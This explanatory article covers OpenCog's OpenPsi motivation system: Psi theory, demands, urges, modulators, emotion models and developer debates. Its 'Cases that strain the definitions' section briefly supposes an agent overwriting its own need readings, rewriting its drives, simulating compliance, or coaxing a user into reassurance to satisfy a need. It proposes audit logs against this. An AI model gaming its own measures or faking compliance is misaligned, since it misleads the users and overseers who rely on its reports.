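# OpenPsi: demands, modulators and goal selection in OpenCog

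## Where OpenPsi came from and the terms it uses

OpenPsi is a component of OpenCog meant to give an artificial agent motives. OpenCog is an open-source project that aims at artificial general intelligence (AGI), software with roughly the breadth of human intelligence. OpenPsi adapts the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory, in which a small set of internal needs drives everything an agent does. By 2011 developers were using OpenPsi to control characters in a game world, and they later used it in humanoid robots from Hanson Robotics.

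An agent that runs OpenPsi has a list of demands, which are internal needs such as energy or certainty, and tries to keep each demand's level within a target range. Stored rules record which action tends to satisfy which demand in which circumstances. The software picks a rule that applies and carries out its action. How far this design determined what the characters and robots did depends on things such as who wrote the rules, what other software the robot ran, and whether the demand levels affected the choice of rule at all.

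### OpenCog and the AtomSpace

OpenCog grew out of two earlier systems that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel built with collaborators. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Webmind, a late-1990s attempt to run many pattern-recognizing agents across the internet. The hardware of the time could not support it. Goertzel's team then built the Novamente Cognition Engine, which kept all knowledge in one shared store that separate processes for reasoning, learning and attention worked on in turn. In January 2008, the company behind Novamente released much of this code as open source, and it became OpenCog.

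OpenCog is a toolkit that people have used to build quite different things. Goertzel's AGI design for it is called CogPrime. Goertzel (2012) explains in *CogPrime Overview* that a CogPrime system uses much of its resources to predict which actions will achieve its goals in the contexts it encounters. OpenPsi's rules likewise link a context, an action and a goal. Goertzel also warned that the code implemented only part of the design, and this distinction between design and code matters for OpenPsi too.

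The shared store is the AtomSpace, a graph database that stores items (nodes) and the connections between them (links). Nodes and links are both called Atoms. To record that a dog is an animal, a programmer creates three Atoms: a node for "dog", a node for "animal" and an inheritance link from "dog" to "animal". A link can join any number of Atoms, including other links, so the database can hold statements about other statements, and rules as well as facts. Linas Vepstas, one of OpenCog's main developers, wrote the pattern matcher, a search program that finds every piece of the graph that fits a template with blanks in it. For example, the template "something is an animal" would return "dog".

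Atoms do not change once they exist, but programs can attach changeable values to them. One such value is the truth value, which consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. The strength is the estimated probability that a statement is true, and the confidence is how far to trust that estimate. *Evaluation and Truth Values*, a chapter of an introductory guide to the AtomSpace, uses a coin toss as an example. For a coin known to be fair, the statement "this will land on heads" has strength 0.5 and confidence 1. For a coin that nobody has examined, the strength may still be 0.5, but the confidence is 0, because the coin might land on tails 99 times in 100. The guide also assigns strength 0.2 and confidence 1 to the statement that people can make rain, since they can do so only in some situations.

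Strength can also express degree. A man 175 centimeters tall might count as "tall" with strength 0.5, even though his height is known. The two uses of strength look the same in the database but follow different mathematical rules.

Programmers also have to distinguish the truth value attached to an Atom from the result of evaluating the Atom, which means running the test it stands for. For example, OpenCog's built-in Atom for "false" evaluates to strength 0 with confidence 1, but the truth value attached to it is the general default of strength 1 with confidence 0. OpenPsi uses both, since a rule has a truth value and the rule's context must be evaluated each time the agent has to act.

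Short-term importance is another number attached to an Atom. It governs how much processor time the Atom gets now, and it is separate from truth, so a statement that is almost certainly false can still be important. Goertzel distinguishes it from long-term importance, which governs whether the Atom is worth keeping in memory. If someone mentions a dog to a robot, the system could raise the short-term importance of the "dog" Atom so that its processes handle that Atom before thousands of others. Some of the importance could spread to linked Atoms such as "animal". When the conversation moves on, the number falls again. The CogPrime design manages this through an artificial economy, with importance as a sort of currency.

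### Dörner's Psi theory and Bach's MicroPsi

Dörner developed Psi theory at the University of Bamberg and set it out in books published in 1999 and 2002. He models the mind as an agent that processes information to keep a fixed set of needs in balance while its surroundings repeatedly disturb that balance. Some needs are bodily, some social and some cognitive. When a need departs from its target level, the agent has an urge, a signal that grows with the gap. A goal is a situation that the agent has learned from experience to associate with relief from an urge, or a step towards such a situation. Dörner also traces abstract problem solving and kindness to others back to needs that they serve.

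Several urges can be active at once, but only one motive governs behavior at any time. The agent chooses it based on the strength of the urge and the chance of satisfying it. A very hungry agent that knows of no food may therefore go for water within reach. To keep the agent from switching back and forth between motives, Dörner adds a selection threshold, which sets how much stronger another motive must be to replace the current one. To pursue the chosen motive, the agent first tries a habitual routine. If none fits, it tries to make a plan, and if planning fails, it explores or turns to another motive.

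Needs also shape what the agent remembers. Dörner's agent stores its know-how in units that each combine a situation, an action and the expected result. The agent receives a pleasure signal when a need becomes better satisfied and a distress signal when it becomes less satisfied. From these signals, it learns to associate the action and its circumstances with something to seek or avoid. Associations fade if the agent rarely uses them. OpenPsi's context-action-goal rules are recognizably derived from these three-part units.

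Perception also depends on needs, though less directly. The agent recognizes an object by forming a guess from partial data and checking it against further details. How thoroughly it checks depends on modulators, which are global settings that change how the agent perceives, thinks and acts. An agent under urgent pressure may look less closely and consider fewer options than it would at ease.

The theory is hard to test as psychology. It has many free parameters, its predictions are mostly qualitative, and the numbers Dörner gives tend to be engineering choices with little experimental support. The account of emotion has somewhat better support, since researchers have fitted simulations of it to people's behavior in experiments and reproduced the performance of different personality types. This is limited evidence, because a model with so many adjustable parameters can fit many patterns.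 Because the theory leaves so many parameters open, anyone who turns it into a program also has to make up a large share of the numbers.

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist then working in Berlin and Osnabrück, wrote such a program and called it MicroPsi. In *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture*, Bach (2016) dates the first version to 2003–2007 and describes it as a framework for simulating cognitive agents, including ones that explore virtual worlds. A user could edit a network of nodes, let activation spread through it, and watch the resulting agent behave. Bach kept Dörner's urges, modulators and selection of motives. He added taxonomies and verbal labels to the theory's representation of knowledge, and his networks could also learn and plan. Researchers also used MicroPsi to control robots, and Bach later rewrote it in Python.

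### From a proposal to abandoned code

In 2011 Zhenhua Cai, Ben Goertzel and Nil Geisweiller proposed implementing Psi theory in OpenCog and named the result OpenPsi. One difficulty was that Psi theory and OpenCog shared little vocabulary. Dörner and Bach wrote about activation spreading through networks, while OpenCog's developers wrote about Atoms, probabilistic logic and the allocation of attention. Cai, Goertzel and Geisweiller argued that the underlying ideas were compatible, so OpenCog could run the Psi model with its own data structures. By then OpenPsi was already controlling non-player characters, which are game characters not controlled by a human, and work on humanoid robots was under way.

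In *OpenPsi*, a later paper on a virtual robot in a game, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues describe their model as a formalization of part of Dörner's theory, with some technical ideas borrowed from MicroPsi. The name OpenPsi therefore does not imply that the model includes the theory's accounts of perception, memory and learning.

When OpenCog's developers began working on robots, they needed a way to choose among large numbers of rules for speech and movement, and they used OpenPsi for this. GHOST, OpenCog's language for writing dialogue and robot behavior, turned the rules written in it into psi rules, the stored links between a context, an action and a goal. A general system for choosing rules does not need to be based on a theory of the mind, and by 2018 the developers were arguing about what OpenPsi was.

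An argument over OpenPsi's structure began when CICS-Oleg (2018) asked, in the bug report *Can't find psi-run-per-demand and psi-step-per-demand*, where two functions had gone. Vepstas answered that OpenPsi was an ongoing experiment in which two subsystems had become tangled. One worked out which rules lead toward a given goal. The other used a model of human psychology, a very naive one in his opinion, to work out which goals to have in a given mood. The developer amebel replied that the code already kept the two apart, with rule selection in one module and the psychological part in another, called "dynamics". Vepstas objected that the two were still tangled if rule selection depended on the dynamics module. He added that no adequate documentation explained what OpenPsi was, how it worked or what problems it solved.

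This exchange also explains why the terms shifted. In Psi theory, a demand is a need, and a goal is a state that the agent tries to bring about to satisfy it. In the rule-selection code, the two had become so similar that amebel suggested dropping "demand" in favor of "goal". In OpenPsi's later code, the words are nearly interchangeable, and a "goal" may be only a label for a group of rules, unconnected to any changing need.

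The code has since fallen out of use. OpenCog declares its main repository, with nearly 29,000 recorded changes, obsolete as of 2021. The maintainers moved the more active parts to separate repositories, and some of what they left behind no longer compiles. OpenPsi is among the parts left behind. The maintainers describe it as a "mashup of two unrelated ideas" and list separating them as work still to do. In a newer overview of the whole project, OpenCog calls the AtomSpace active, stable and supported as of 2025. Its list of "fossils" includes the reasoning system, the attention system, GHOST and the software for Hanson Robotics' Eva and Sophia. The list does not name OpenPsi, but it covers every repository marked obsolete, including OpenPsi's.

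The maintainers say these components validated some design ideas and then "turned out to be unworkable." Goertzel and colleagues instead blame problems of scale and ease of use in the old software. They responded by rebuilding OpenCog almost from scratch as a new system, Hyperon, while keeping its main ideas. Papers from 2025 and 2026 redesign OpenPsi for newer systems. One of them, *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026), describes agents that act mainly through conversation.

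### The loop in outline

Suppose a virtual robot has two demands, energy and certainty. As it moves about, its energy drops below the target range, which produces an urge that grows as the level keeps falling. The urge gives weight to the goal of restoring energy. The software searches the AtomSpace for psi rules whose contexts match the present situation. It might find one rule linking nearby food and the action of eating to the energy goal, and another linking an open path and the action of exploring to the certainty goal. If there is food nearby and the path is open, both rules apply. The system then picks one, a step called action selection. It probably picks the eating rule, because the need for energy is stronger, and the robot eats. According to Mikeda and Goertzel, needs determine what the agent pursues, while modulators determine how it does so. Eating raises the energy level and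 the urge subsides. Next time, the need for certainty may weigh more, and the robot goes exploring.

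## How an internal need becomes a weighted goal

In OpenPsi, demands, urges and goals are distinct. Energy is a demand, and a robot could read its level from its battery charge. When the level leaves its target range, the resulting urge grows with the gap but doesn't specify what to do. A goal is a state that would relieve the urge, such as being connected to a charger.

Demands stay the same while the agent runs, but urges come and go, and goals are more flexible still. A robot with low energy might head for the charger in the kitchen, find the door locked and look for a spare battery instead, which changes its goal but not its demand for energy. One goal can also serve several demands. By asking a person where the charger is, the robot might get its energy back, fill a gap in its knowledge and start a friendly conversation.

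Bach defines a drive as a demand plus its urge indicator, which compares the target with the current level. He defines a motive as an urge plus a goal situation. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), a paper on designs for AGI, describes a motive in MicroPsi as an urge bound to a learned goal and a plan for reaching it. This is close to Bach's definition, since he treats the situations that lead up to a goal as the plan. The agent learns these situations by reinforcement that runs backwards through its record of recent events, starting from the moment of relief.

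### Bodily, social and cognitive demands

The bodily demands in Psi theory are food, water and integrity (freedom from damage). A body regulates much of its state automatically, and these demands affect behavior only when that is not enough. The agent then looks for food, warmth, rest or healing, or escapes from danger. Bach's list has no separate demand for survival, but an agent that looks after its body will tend to survive.

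The main social demand is affiliation. Signs of acceptance from others raise its level, signs of rejection lower it, and it also falls with time. This lets people reward or punish an agent without using anything material. A plea for help lowers the agent's affiliation, but the agent can expect acceptance if it helps. The theory explains some kindness to others this way. Bach adds internal legitimacy, which he compares to honor. It is the need to live up to norms that the agent has made its own.

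The two main cognitive demands are certainty and competence. Certainty concerns how well the agent can predict its surroundings. Suppose a virtual robot walks into an unfamiliar cave and the floor gives way where it expected solid rock. Its certainty drops, and it can restore it by exploring until its predictions work again. An agent might also avoid surprises by never going anywhere new. Psi theory discourages this by requiring the cognitive demands to be satisfied regularly, so avoiding surprises does not keep certainty high forever.

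Competence concerns what the agent can do. If a robot knows exactly where a high object and the blocks are but repeatedly fails to build steps up to the object, its certainty is high and its competence at building is low. Psi theory separates this task-specific competence from general competence, the agent's overall ability to satisfy its demands. Failing lowers competence, and so does expecting to fail. Bach also lists aesthetics as a cognitive demand, which covers both a liking for certain stimuli and a preference for better ways of representing a problem.

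An OpenPsi agent does not need all of these, and a game character might have only energy and certainty. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), which uses OpenCog's terms to describe a general design for AGI, leaves the initial drives to the system's human creators. For a robot in a preschool, Goertzel suggests top-level goals such as pleasing the teacher, learning new information and skills, and protecting the robot's body. These resemble affiliation, the two main cognitive demands and integrity, respectively, but he does not give them levels or target ranges.

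Developers also have to decide how the levels change. In a later version of MicroPsi, each need has a gain, which sets how much a success raises its level, and a loss, which sets how much a frustration lowers it. Bach suggests that these settings could give agents with the same demands different personalities. In an extraverted agent, affiliation would fall quickly and rise sharply with each friendly contact. An agent prone to anxiety would lose more certainty and competence when something went wrong.

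### From a level to a weight

The computation starts with a measurement. The software reads or estimates the level of each demand and compares it with the target. In Psi theory, the urge is proportional to the gap:

urge = k × (target − level)

Here k is a constant that sets how strongly the agent responds to a given gap. This form assumes that the need has a single target and has fallen below it. If the target is a range, a simple version sets the urge to zero inside the range and, outside it, measures the gap from the nearer edge. The upper edge matters more for some demands than for others. A full battery is rarely a problem, but a robot whose certainty is above its range might have nothing left to learn where it is.

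The following example uses invented numbers. Levels run from 0 to 1, k is 1, and the target ranges are 0.6 to 0.9 for energy and 0.5 to 0.8 for certainty.

| Time step | Energy level | Energy urge | Certainty level | Certainty urge | Goal with more weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Restore energy |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 | Restore certainty |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0 | Restore energy |

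At the first step, energy and certainty are both too low, but energy has the larger gap, so the robot eats, which brings energy back into its range. Meanwhile, an unexpected event lowers certainty further, so at the second step the robot explores. Exploring restores certainty but uses up energy, and by the third step the robot needs to eat again. The sequence "eat, explore, eat" follows from the levels and the effects of each action, without anyone having programmed it.

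The robot's choice of goal also depends on k. If the developer sets k to 3 for certainty and leaves it at 1 for energy, the certainty urge at the first step becomes 0.15, and the robot explores while short of energy. This behavior results from the setting, though an observer might attribute it to curiosity.

The urge must then give weight to a goal. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, this weight is the short-term importance of the Atom that represents the goal. When the system switches from one top-level goal to another, the first goal's Atom loses importance and the second's gains it. This uses OpenCog's existing attention mechanism, but it makes a goal's weight depend less directly on need, because importance spreads among all the Atoms in the AtomSpace, and in a more advanced system reasoning could adjust it too. If a visitor talks about food to a fully charged robot, some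 importance could spread from the "food" Atom to the robot's energy goal, which would gain weight without any urge behind it. The weight affects behavior only if the software uses it when choosing a rule.

A strong urge can sometimes wait, while a weaker one cannot. The later version of MicroPsi therefore calculates urgency separately, from the time left to act:

urgency = importance × ((k − time left) / k)²

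In this formula, k is a length of time, and urgency is zero until less than k remains. If k is ten minutes, urgency reaches a quarter of its maximum with five minutes left and 81 percent with one minute left. A robot could therefore deal with a small leak before a large but slow drain on its battery.

### The 2026 formula and conversational needs

Mikeda and Goertzel keep the comparison with a target but let the urge grow unevenly. For each need, they write:

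u = ω · φ(t − n)

The urge is u, the importance of the need is ω, the target is t, and φ is a nonlinear function, such as an S-shaped curve. The function is nonlinear so that small shortfalls produce little pressure and large ones produce much more.

This can change which goal carries more weight. In the first step of the example, if the target is the lower edge of each range and φ squares the gap, the energy urge becomes 0.01 and the certainty urge 0.0025. Certainty is three times as important, but its weighted urge is still only 0.0075, so the robot now eats first. An S-shaped curve flattens at the top, so once a need is very badly unmet, more deprivation adds little to the urge.

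Mikeda and Goertzel call n a need deficit, and elsewhere they describe each need as a gap from its target, but the formula works only if n is the need's current level. If n were a deficit, the urge would weaken as the need got worse. With a target of 0.8, for example, a rise in the deficit from 0.1 to 0.5 would shrink t − n from 0.7 to 0.3. Their description of learning also supports reading n as a level, because they count an increase in n after an action as a success, and a successful action should reduce a deficit.

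The logistic function, the standard S-shaped curve, equals 0.5 when its input is zero, so a need exactly on target would still exert half its maximum pressure unless the programmer shifted the curve. Mikeda and Goertzel say that the agent should keep each need within a band, but the formula has only one target, and the pressure it produces weakens as the level rises above that target. An agent that was giving too much care would feel no pressure from the formula to give less, even though they explicitly do not want an agent that tries to maximize nurturing forever.

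The needs themselves are now suited to conversation. The table sorts them into Psi theory's three groups.

| Group | Bach | Mikeda and Goertzel |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Food, water, integrity | None |
| Social | Affiliation, internal legitimacy | Affiliation, affinity, legitimacy, nurturing |
| Cognitive | Competence, uncertainty reduction, aesthetics | Competence, uncertainty reduction, aesthetic coherence |

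Uncertainty reduction is another name for the demand for certainty. Affinity is the quality of the contact between the agent and the user, and nurturing is care for the user. Legitimacy for Bach includes honor and acceptance by a group, but here it mostly means staying within ethical and safety limits. For social robots, Mikeda and Goertzel propose bringing back bodily concerns alongside these needs, though they only sketch how.

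Two proposed agents illustrate the needs. CompanionAgent guides people through reflection and meditation. When a student arrives in distress, the pressure from nurturing, affinity and competence rises sharply while legitimacy stays normal. The agent responds with empathy and then a breathing exercise. ResearchAgent gives more weight to competence and uncertainty reduction and less to nurturing. A request to summarize research on sleep and memory is so broad that it raises the need to reduce uncertainty, so the agent asks what the user wants to know before searching.

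These are worked examples of a design, without experimental results. They also show that a conversational need is much harder to measure than a bodily one. A sensor can measure a battery's charge, but CompanionAgent must estimate its nurturing level from signs of distress in what someone writes. If it mistakes a joke for distress, the formula will produce an urge based on that mistake.

### Cases that strain the definitions

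Suppose a developer gives a virtual robot a demand for water and puts it in a world without any. As the water level falls, the urge grows, and no action can reduce that urge. Mikeda and Goertzel's formula bases the urge only on the gap and the importance of the need, not on whether the robot can meet it. If the urge alone set the goal's weight, the robot could keep looking for water indefinitely and neglect everything else.

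In Psi theory the agent also weighs its chance of success, so the robot can turn to something achievable even though its thirst remains. Failing to satisfy the thirst still lowers its general competence, which creates a second urge that success at another task could relieve. Bach describes how an agent that has run out of ways to reach a goal stops pursuing it. Its demand for affiliation also increases, which leads it to look for support, a reasonable response for a robot with people nearby.

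Another problem arises if the agent can change its own reading. A robot could raise its recorded energy level by charging its battery or by overwriting the number in the AtomSpace. Both reduce the urge in the same way, because it is calculated from the recorded level rather than the actual charge. The simplest protection is to give the robot no action that writes to that number. This works for a fixed set of hand-written rules, but *The General Theory of General Intelligence* proposes that advanced systems should eventually be able to modify their own basic drives. Such a system could reduce the urge without changing the reading, by lowering the need's target or importance.

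Mikeda and Goertzel recognize the related risk that a system could learn to simulate compliance while pursuing something else. They propose keeping auditable records of its internal states and actions. This could work well for a battery, because an auditor would notice if the recorded level rose while the robot was away from a charger. Cheating by a conversational agent could be harder to detect. If the agent estimates a student's distress from the student's words, it can satisfy its need for nurturing by getting the student to say that everything is fine. The record would look normal because the reading came from a real conversation.

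In the third case, the goal comes from a user, as when someone tells the robot to fetch a red block. The robot doesn't need the block itself, but Bach rules out goals that serve no demand, so the request has to connect to one. The most likely demands are affiliation, since the person may be pleased, and competence, since fetching the block is a chance to succeed at something. Goertzel's top-level goal of pleasing the teacher would also give the robot a reason to fetch it.

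This keeps the theory intact but makes obedience conditional. A robot that fetches blocks for approval has less reason to fetch them once it has had plenty of approval, and a low battery may outweigh the request. That may suit a game character, which should seem to act on its own motives, but a user who wants a dependable assistant would probably prefer the request to have its own weight. The developer can do this by storing the request as a goal with a fixed weight. The request then doesn't depend on any need, so the robot's motives no longer explain why it fetched the block.

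### Replacing "demand" with "goal"

In a reply to CICS-Oleg, Amen Belayneh (amebel) suggested dropping the word "demand" from the rule-selection code, where goals without needs behind them were already common. Belayneh also proposed renaming the module after goal-oriented action planning, a technique from the games industry.

This was a sensible description of the code. In the same discussion, Vepstas used "demands" for things one might want to accomplish, such as raising a hand or scratching a knee. Neither has a level that falls over time or a range to stay within. Vepstas also hoped to use the task-planning part for robot movement, speech and logical deduction, where planning may not involve needs at all.

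Calling a demand a "goal" leaves out the features that make it useful for explaining behavior. A demand returns when its level drops, whereas an agent can complete a goal permanently. A demand's level can also be too high, and the same demand can support different goals at different times. For example, if a robot's "greet people" goal has a fixed weight, that weight stays the same however many people it greets. If the weight comes from a demand for affiliation, the robot may stop greeting people for a while because it has had enough company, and its developers can check the demand's level to see whether that is why it stopped.

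## How modulators change the manner of acting, and what they have to do with emotion

A robot heading for its charger can rush and bump into a chair, or it can stop to check that the door is open, with the same goal and the same demand behind it. In Psi theory, this difference comes from modulators. OpenPsi adopted four of them: activation, resolution level, securing threshold and selection threshold. Each is a single number that influences several mental processes. Bach says their purpose is to reduce the complexity of thinking, since an agent cannot examine everything in full detail all the time.

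### What each modulator does

Activation, which Bach calls arousal, is the agent's readiness to act. It rises with the combined strength and urgency of the agent's unmet needs. A highly activated agent puts more energy into its actions, responds more strongly to what it senses and reacts faster.

The resolution level sets how much detail the agent takes in and processes. A strong urge raises it and urgency lowers it, so it is highest when something matters a lot but isn't urgent. A robot looking for food at a high resolution level might inspect a berry and recall similar berries that made it ill, while at a low level it would see something round and red and eat it.

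The securing threshold sets how often the agent checks its surroundings while it is doing something else. Bach also calls it the securing rate, a clearer name because a higher rate means more checks. Uncertainty and low competence raise the rate, and a strong, urgent motive lowers it. A robot in an unfamiliar cave would keep stopping to look around, but it would walk straight on if it knew the path and its battery were nearly empty.

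The selection threshold makes it harder for other goals to replace the current one. It rises with the strength and urgency of the current goal and falls when the agent's general competence is low. A high threshold makes the agent persistent, sometimes stubborn, while a low one lets it switch to whatever has become slightly more pressing, so it may never finish anything.

Bach, Coutinho and Lichtinger (2019), in *Extending MicroPsi's Model of Motivation and Emotion for Conversational Agents*, give a formula for the value that activation moves toward:

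activation = (total urge + total urgency) / limit − 1

The limit is the largest weight of any need, and activation ranges from −1 to 1. When urges are totalled, each further urge adds only part of the amount remaining below the limit, so even a dozen moderate urges cannot exceed it. The formula for the resolution level starts with the urge behind the current goal and reduces it by the goal's urgency. These formulas come from MicroPsi, and OpenPsi's programmers could have chosen others.

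Modulators in MicroPsi change gradually. Each has a volatility, which sets how quickly it reacts, and a decay time, which sets how long it takes to return to its default. An agent that has just been frightened therefore stays jumpy for a while. Personality can show in the modulators as well as in the needs. Bach suggests that a conscientious agent would have a high selection threshold, and that its demands might have less effect on its activation and resolution level.

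### A sudden threat

Suppose a virtual robot is building steps up to a high object when a boulder starts rolling toward it. In this example, the numbers are invented and every need has a weight of 1. The robot's urge to finish the steps is 0.5, with no urgency. The boulder threatens its integrity, which adds an urge of 0.8 and an urgency of 0.8. The two urges total 0.9 instead of 1.3, because the new one fills only 80 percent of the 0.5 left below the limit of 1. The example simplifies the resolution level to the total urge minus the total urgency.

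| Moment | Total urge | Total urgency | Activation | Resolution level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the steps | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Boulder approaching | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Safe, with its needs nearly met | 0.1 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

Activation shoots up, so the robot moves quickly. Its resolution level drops, and it might run past a safe ledge without noticing it.

When the boulder appears, the selection threshold still makes the building goal harder to replace. If the threshold is 0.2, a rival goal needs an urge above 0.7 to take over, and the urge to escape is 0.8. Escape then becomes the current goal, and its strength and urgency raise the threshold, so the robot will not stop for food on the way.

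The securing rate could rise or fall as a boulder approaches. Urgency lowers it, which suits a robot that knows how to dodge a boulder and only has to run. A robot that has never faced one is uncertain and has little competence for the task, and both raise the rate. If its general competence is also low, its selection threshold drops. It may keep looking around and switch between running and hiding while the boulder gets closer.

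Once the robot is safe and nothing is pressing, the subtraction gives it a resolution level as low as it had in front of the boulder, so a contented robot is as careless as a frightened one. Yet Bach and colleagues describe bliss as a pleasant state with a high resolution level. To match this, a programmer would have to add something to the subtraction, such as a high default value that urgency lowers.

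### The claim that emotions are configurations

Psi theory treats an emotion as a state of the whole system, so an agent built on it has no variable for each emotion. Many other programs do have one. A game developer, for example, can set a character's anger to 0.8 and play an angry animation. Cai, Goertzel and colleagues remark in *Dynamics of a computational affective model inspired by Dörner's PSI theory* that the theory had had little influence on computer models of emotion because Dörner formulated it within psychology.

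On this account, unmet needs and the agent's estimates of its own competence and certainty set the modulators, which change how the agent perceives, remembers, plans and acts. The pleasure and distress signals that come with changes in its needs give its state a positive or negative tone, called valence. A valence combined with a characteristic way of perceiving and acting is what people call an emotion. A system in the right configuration therefore already has the emotion, and its programmer does not need to write a separate component for it.

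In a program, the links from needs to modulators and from modulators to behavior hold because the programmer built them in. The role of valence has support from outside the theory. Rust (2026) writes in the encyclopedia entry *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States* that pleasantness or unpleasantness unites these phenomena. The claim that emotions consist only of a valence and a way of acting is doubtful, because all emotions could involve both and still involve something else.

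Under the theory, an agent must also be able to reflect on its own state to experience an emotion, so a simple game character could be in a state of fear without feeling afraid. This claim is about how emotions function, and it leaves open whether a machine feels anything.

The account works best for emotions that differ mainly in intensity. Bach describes both joy and bliss as a strong reward from satisfying a demand. One modulator, activation, is enough to separate them, since it is high in joy and low in bliss. Eating after a long hunger might bring joy, and listening to music might bring bliss.

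In Bach's scheme, fear is high activation plus distress at an event the agent expects to be harmful. Anger arises when an obstacle, usually another agent, has visibly kept the agent from a goal that matters to it. It combines distress with high activation, a low resolution level and a high selection threshold, and the angry agent wants to punish whoever was in the way.

The robot running from the boulder has all of those modulator settings and is in distress, but it is not angry. Its state differs from anger in what it is about, since fear concerns a harm to come and anger concerns someone who got in the way. Bach allows for this by treating such emotions as directed, meaning that they attach to an object or a situation. This saves the account but changes its claim, because anger now also requires a judgment about who did what, which no modulator contains.

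Another modulator could help distinguish fear from anger. The 2019 version of MicroPsi adds dominance, which reflects how well the agent expects to deal with the thing it is attending to. Low dominance tends to make the agent retreat, as in fear, and high dominance tends to make it approach, as in anger. This distinction would usually hold, but a person can be furious with someone far too powerful to confront.

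Social emotions depend on still more factors. Bach and colleagues characterize 32 emotions along 21 dimensions, of which only valence, arousal and dominance are modulators. The others include the agent's social status, its self-esteem and whether an expectation came true. Envy, for example, involves another agent whose status is higher without a matching difference in esteem.

Bach and colleagues tried out the model on videos of human actors, marking events that would matter to each person's needs, such as a success or a rejection. The software then displayed the resulting modulators and emotions. They report that it could reproduce the actors' emotional dynamics, but do not regard this as enough to show that the model is psychologically adequate. The people marking the videos also did a hard part of the work themselves by deciding which events mattered and to which need.

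### The dispute over OpenPsi's psychology

Vepstas, who also called OpenPsi's psychology naive, said in November 2018 that its concept of emotion was incorrect, because emotions "are something different". In the same discussion, which CICS-Oleg had started, he called the code that updated the modulators "squonky". He pointed to a review paper and to the code for the robot Eva for a better account of emotion.

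Faulty code would not make the theory wrong. Vepstas's complaint about the concept of emotion is more serious, although he did not say in that comment what emotions are instead. His complaint has some substance, because if OpenPsi identified emotions from modulators and valence alone, it would confuse states that people easily tell apart, such as fear and anger.

A comment in *OpenPsi assumption of context-free goal fulfilment seems incorrect* (2019), a bug report on how actions affect goals, called the theory of psychology in OpenPsi "not very good". According to the comment, other published models of emotion were far better and mostly just as simple. Simplicity does not justify using a crude model if an equally simple one is more accurate, but the comment did not name such a model.

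In their 2023 paper on Hyperon, Goertzel and colleagues concede that the approach is "in some ways crude and oversimplified" but give three reasons for keeping it. They believe it adequately explains how emotions connect with the rest of a cognitive system. It offers a way to give an AGI rough analogues of human emotions, though they add that developers will only sometimes want this. It also helps researchers think systematically about emotions that an AGI might have but humans do not.

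The last reason is the hardest for critics to dismiss because it does not depend on an accurate model of people. A machine that can use extra processors in an emergency could combine very high activation with a very high resolution level. People may have no word for that state, but a developer could still describe it by its modulators. The idea of rough analogues is easier to criticize, because a robot that acts frightened when it should act angry has failed to do what its designers wanted, even if its modulators explain the behavior well.

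### Appraisal in the Loving AI project

Telling fear from anger requires appraisal, which means evaluating an event's significance for the agent's needs and goals. *Loving AI* (Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues, 2017) describes a project to have Hanson Robotics' robot Sophia hold compassionate conversations with people. The project's developers added some appraisal to OpenPsi by extending it with aspects of the Component Process Model, a theory of emotion by the psychologist Klaus Scherer.

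In Scherer's model, an emotion begins with an event that bears on the agent's needs, goals or values. The agent evaluates the event and its consequences against a set of criteria, at several levels of processing, and can revise the result as it learns more. Suppose a robot hears a loud bang behind it. It quickly classifies the bang as new and possibly dangerous, and its activation rises. It then turns, sees that a visitor has dropped a book, and judges that nothing it needs is at risk. If the visitor had thrown the book at the robot, the same bang could have led to something like anger.

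Psi theory and Scherer's model fit together fairly well. Modulators describe the state an agent is in, while appraisal explains how an event produced that state and what the state is about. This mattered for Sophia because the robot had to show emotion through its tone of voice and choice of facial and bodily animations. The developers also wanted emotional factors to modulate how the software thought and selected actions. They had trained neural networks to estimate a person's emotion from the face and voice, which gave the robot something to evaluate.

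It is less clear how much of this ran on the robot. The developers say that a small pilot study in September 2017 used some of their new technology and left the rest for later studies. Their main technical task for the following six months was to integrate more of OpenCog's emotion and motivation framework into the robot's software. People's reactions to Sophia in the pilot are therefore poor evidence for or against the extended model of emotion.

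### The six modulators of 2026

Mikeda and Goertzel adapt the modulators to agents that mostly talk. They take valence and dominance from the pleasure-arousal-dominance model, a standard psychological model of emotion, by way of the 2019 version of MicroPsi. Each of their six modulators summarizes the agent's current needs and urges.

| Modulator | What it regulates | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
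| Valence | Positive or negative tone of thinking | Balance of pleasure and pain signals |
| Arousal | Processing speed and readiness to act | Sum of the active urges |
| Dominance | Tendency to approach or avoid | Expected reward and current competence |
| Resolution level | Detail versus speed | Difference between overall urge and urgency |
| Focus | Stability of goals and the confidence required before asserting something | Strength and urgency of the leading goal |
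| Exteroception | Attention to the user versus inner reflection | Ratio of needs that the agent can address outwardly to those it can address inwardly |

Activation is now called arousal, and the selection threshold is now called focus. Settings specific to an application are combinations of the six modulators. A "teaching mode", for instance, might consist of a high resolution level, raised focus and moderate dominance. Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that the choice of modulators is not settled.

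The new design merges the securing threshold into focus, on the grounds that checking works differently in a text conversation than in a body moving through space. In MicroPsi, an urgent goal makes the agent more reluctant to switch goals and less inclined to stop and check. In the new design, an urgent goal raises focus, which makes the agent require more confidence before it asserts anything. If a user reports an emergency, higher focus would make the agent hold firmly to the goal of helping but also make it slower to commit to an answer. Separate settings for goal persistence and required confidence would avoid this problem.

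The worked examples do not always follow from the table either. In the example of the distressed student, several of CompanionAgent's needs become much less satisfied at once. This should produce pain signals and a negative valence, but Mikeda and Goertzel give the agent a "warm" valence. Warmth is a sensible attitude toward a distressed student, but something other than the balance of pleasure and pain would have to produce it.

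### Setting the modulators before the appraisal

In each turn of a conversation, Mikeda and Goertzel's agent estimates its needs, derives its modulators from them, and only then appraises the situation, using the modulators as one of the inputs. The same agent can therefore interpret the same remark differently depending on its needs. If a user writes, "Fine, do what you like," the agent might take this as a rejection when its need for affiliation is badly unmet, but as permission when that need is satisfied.

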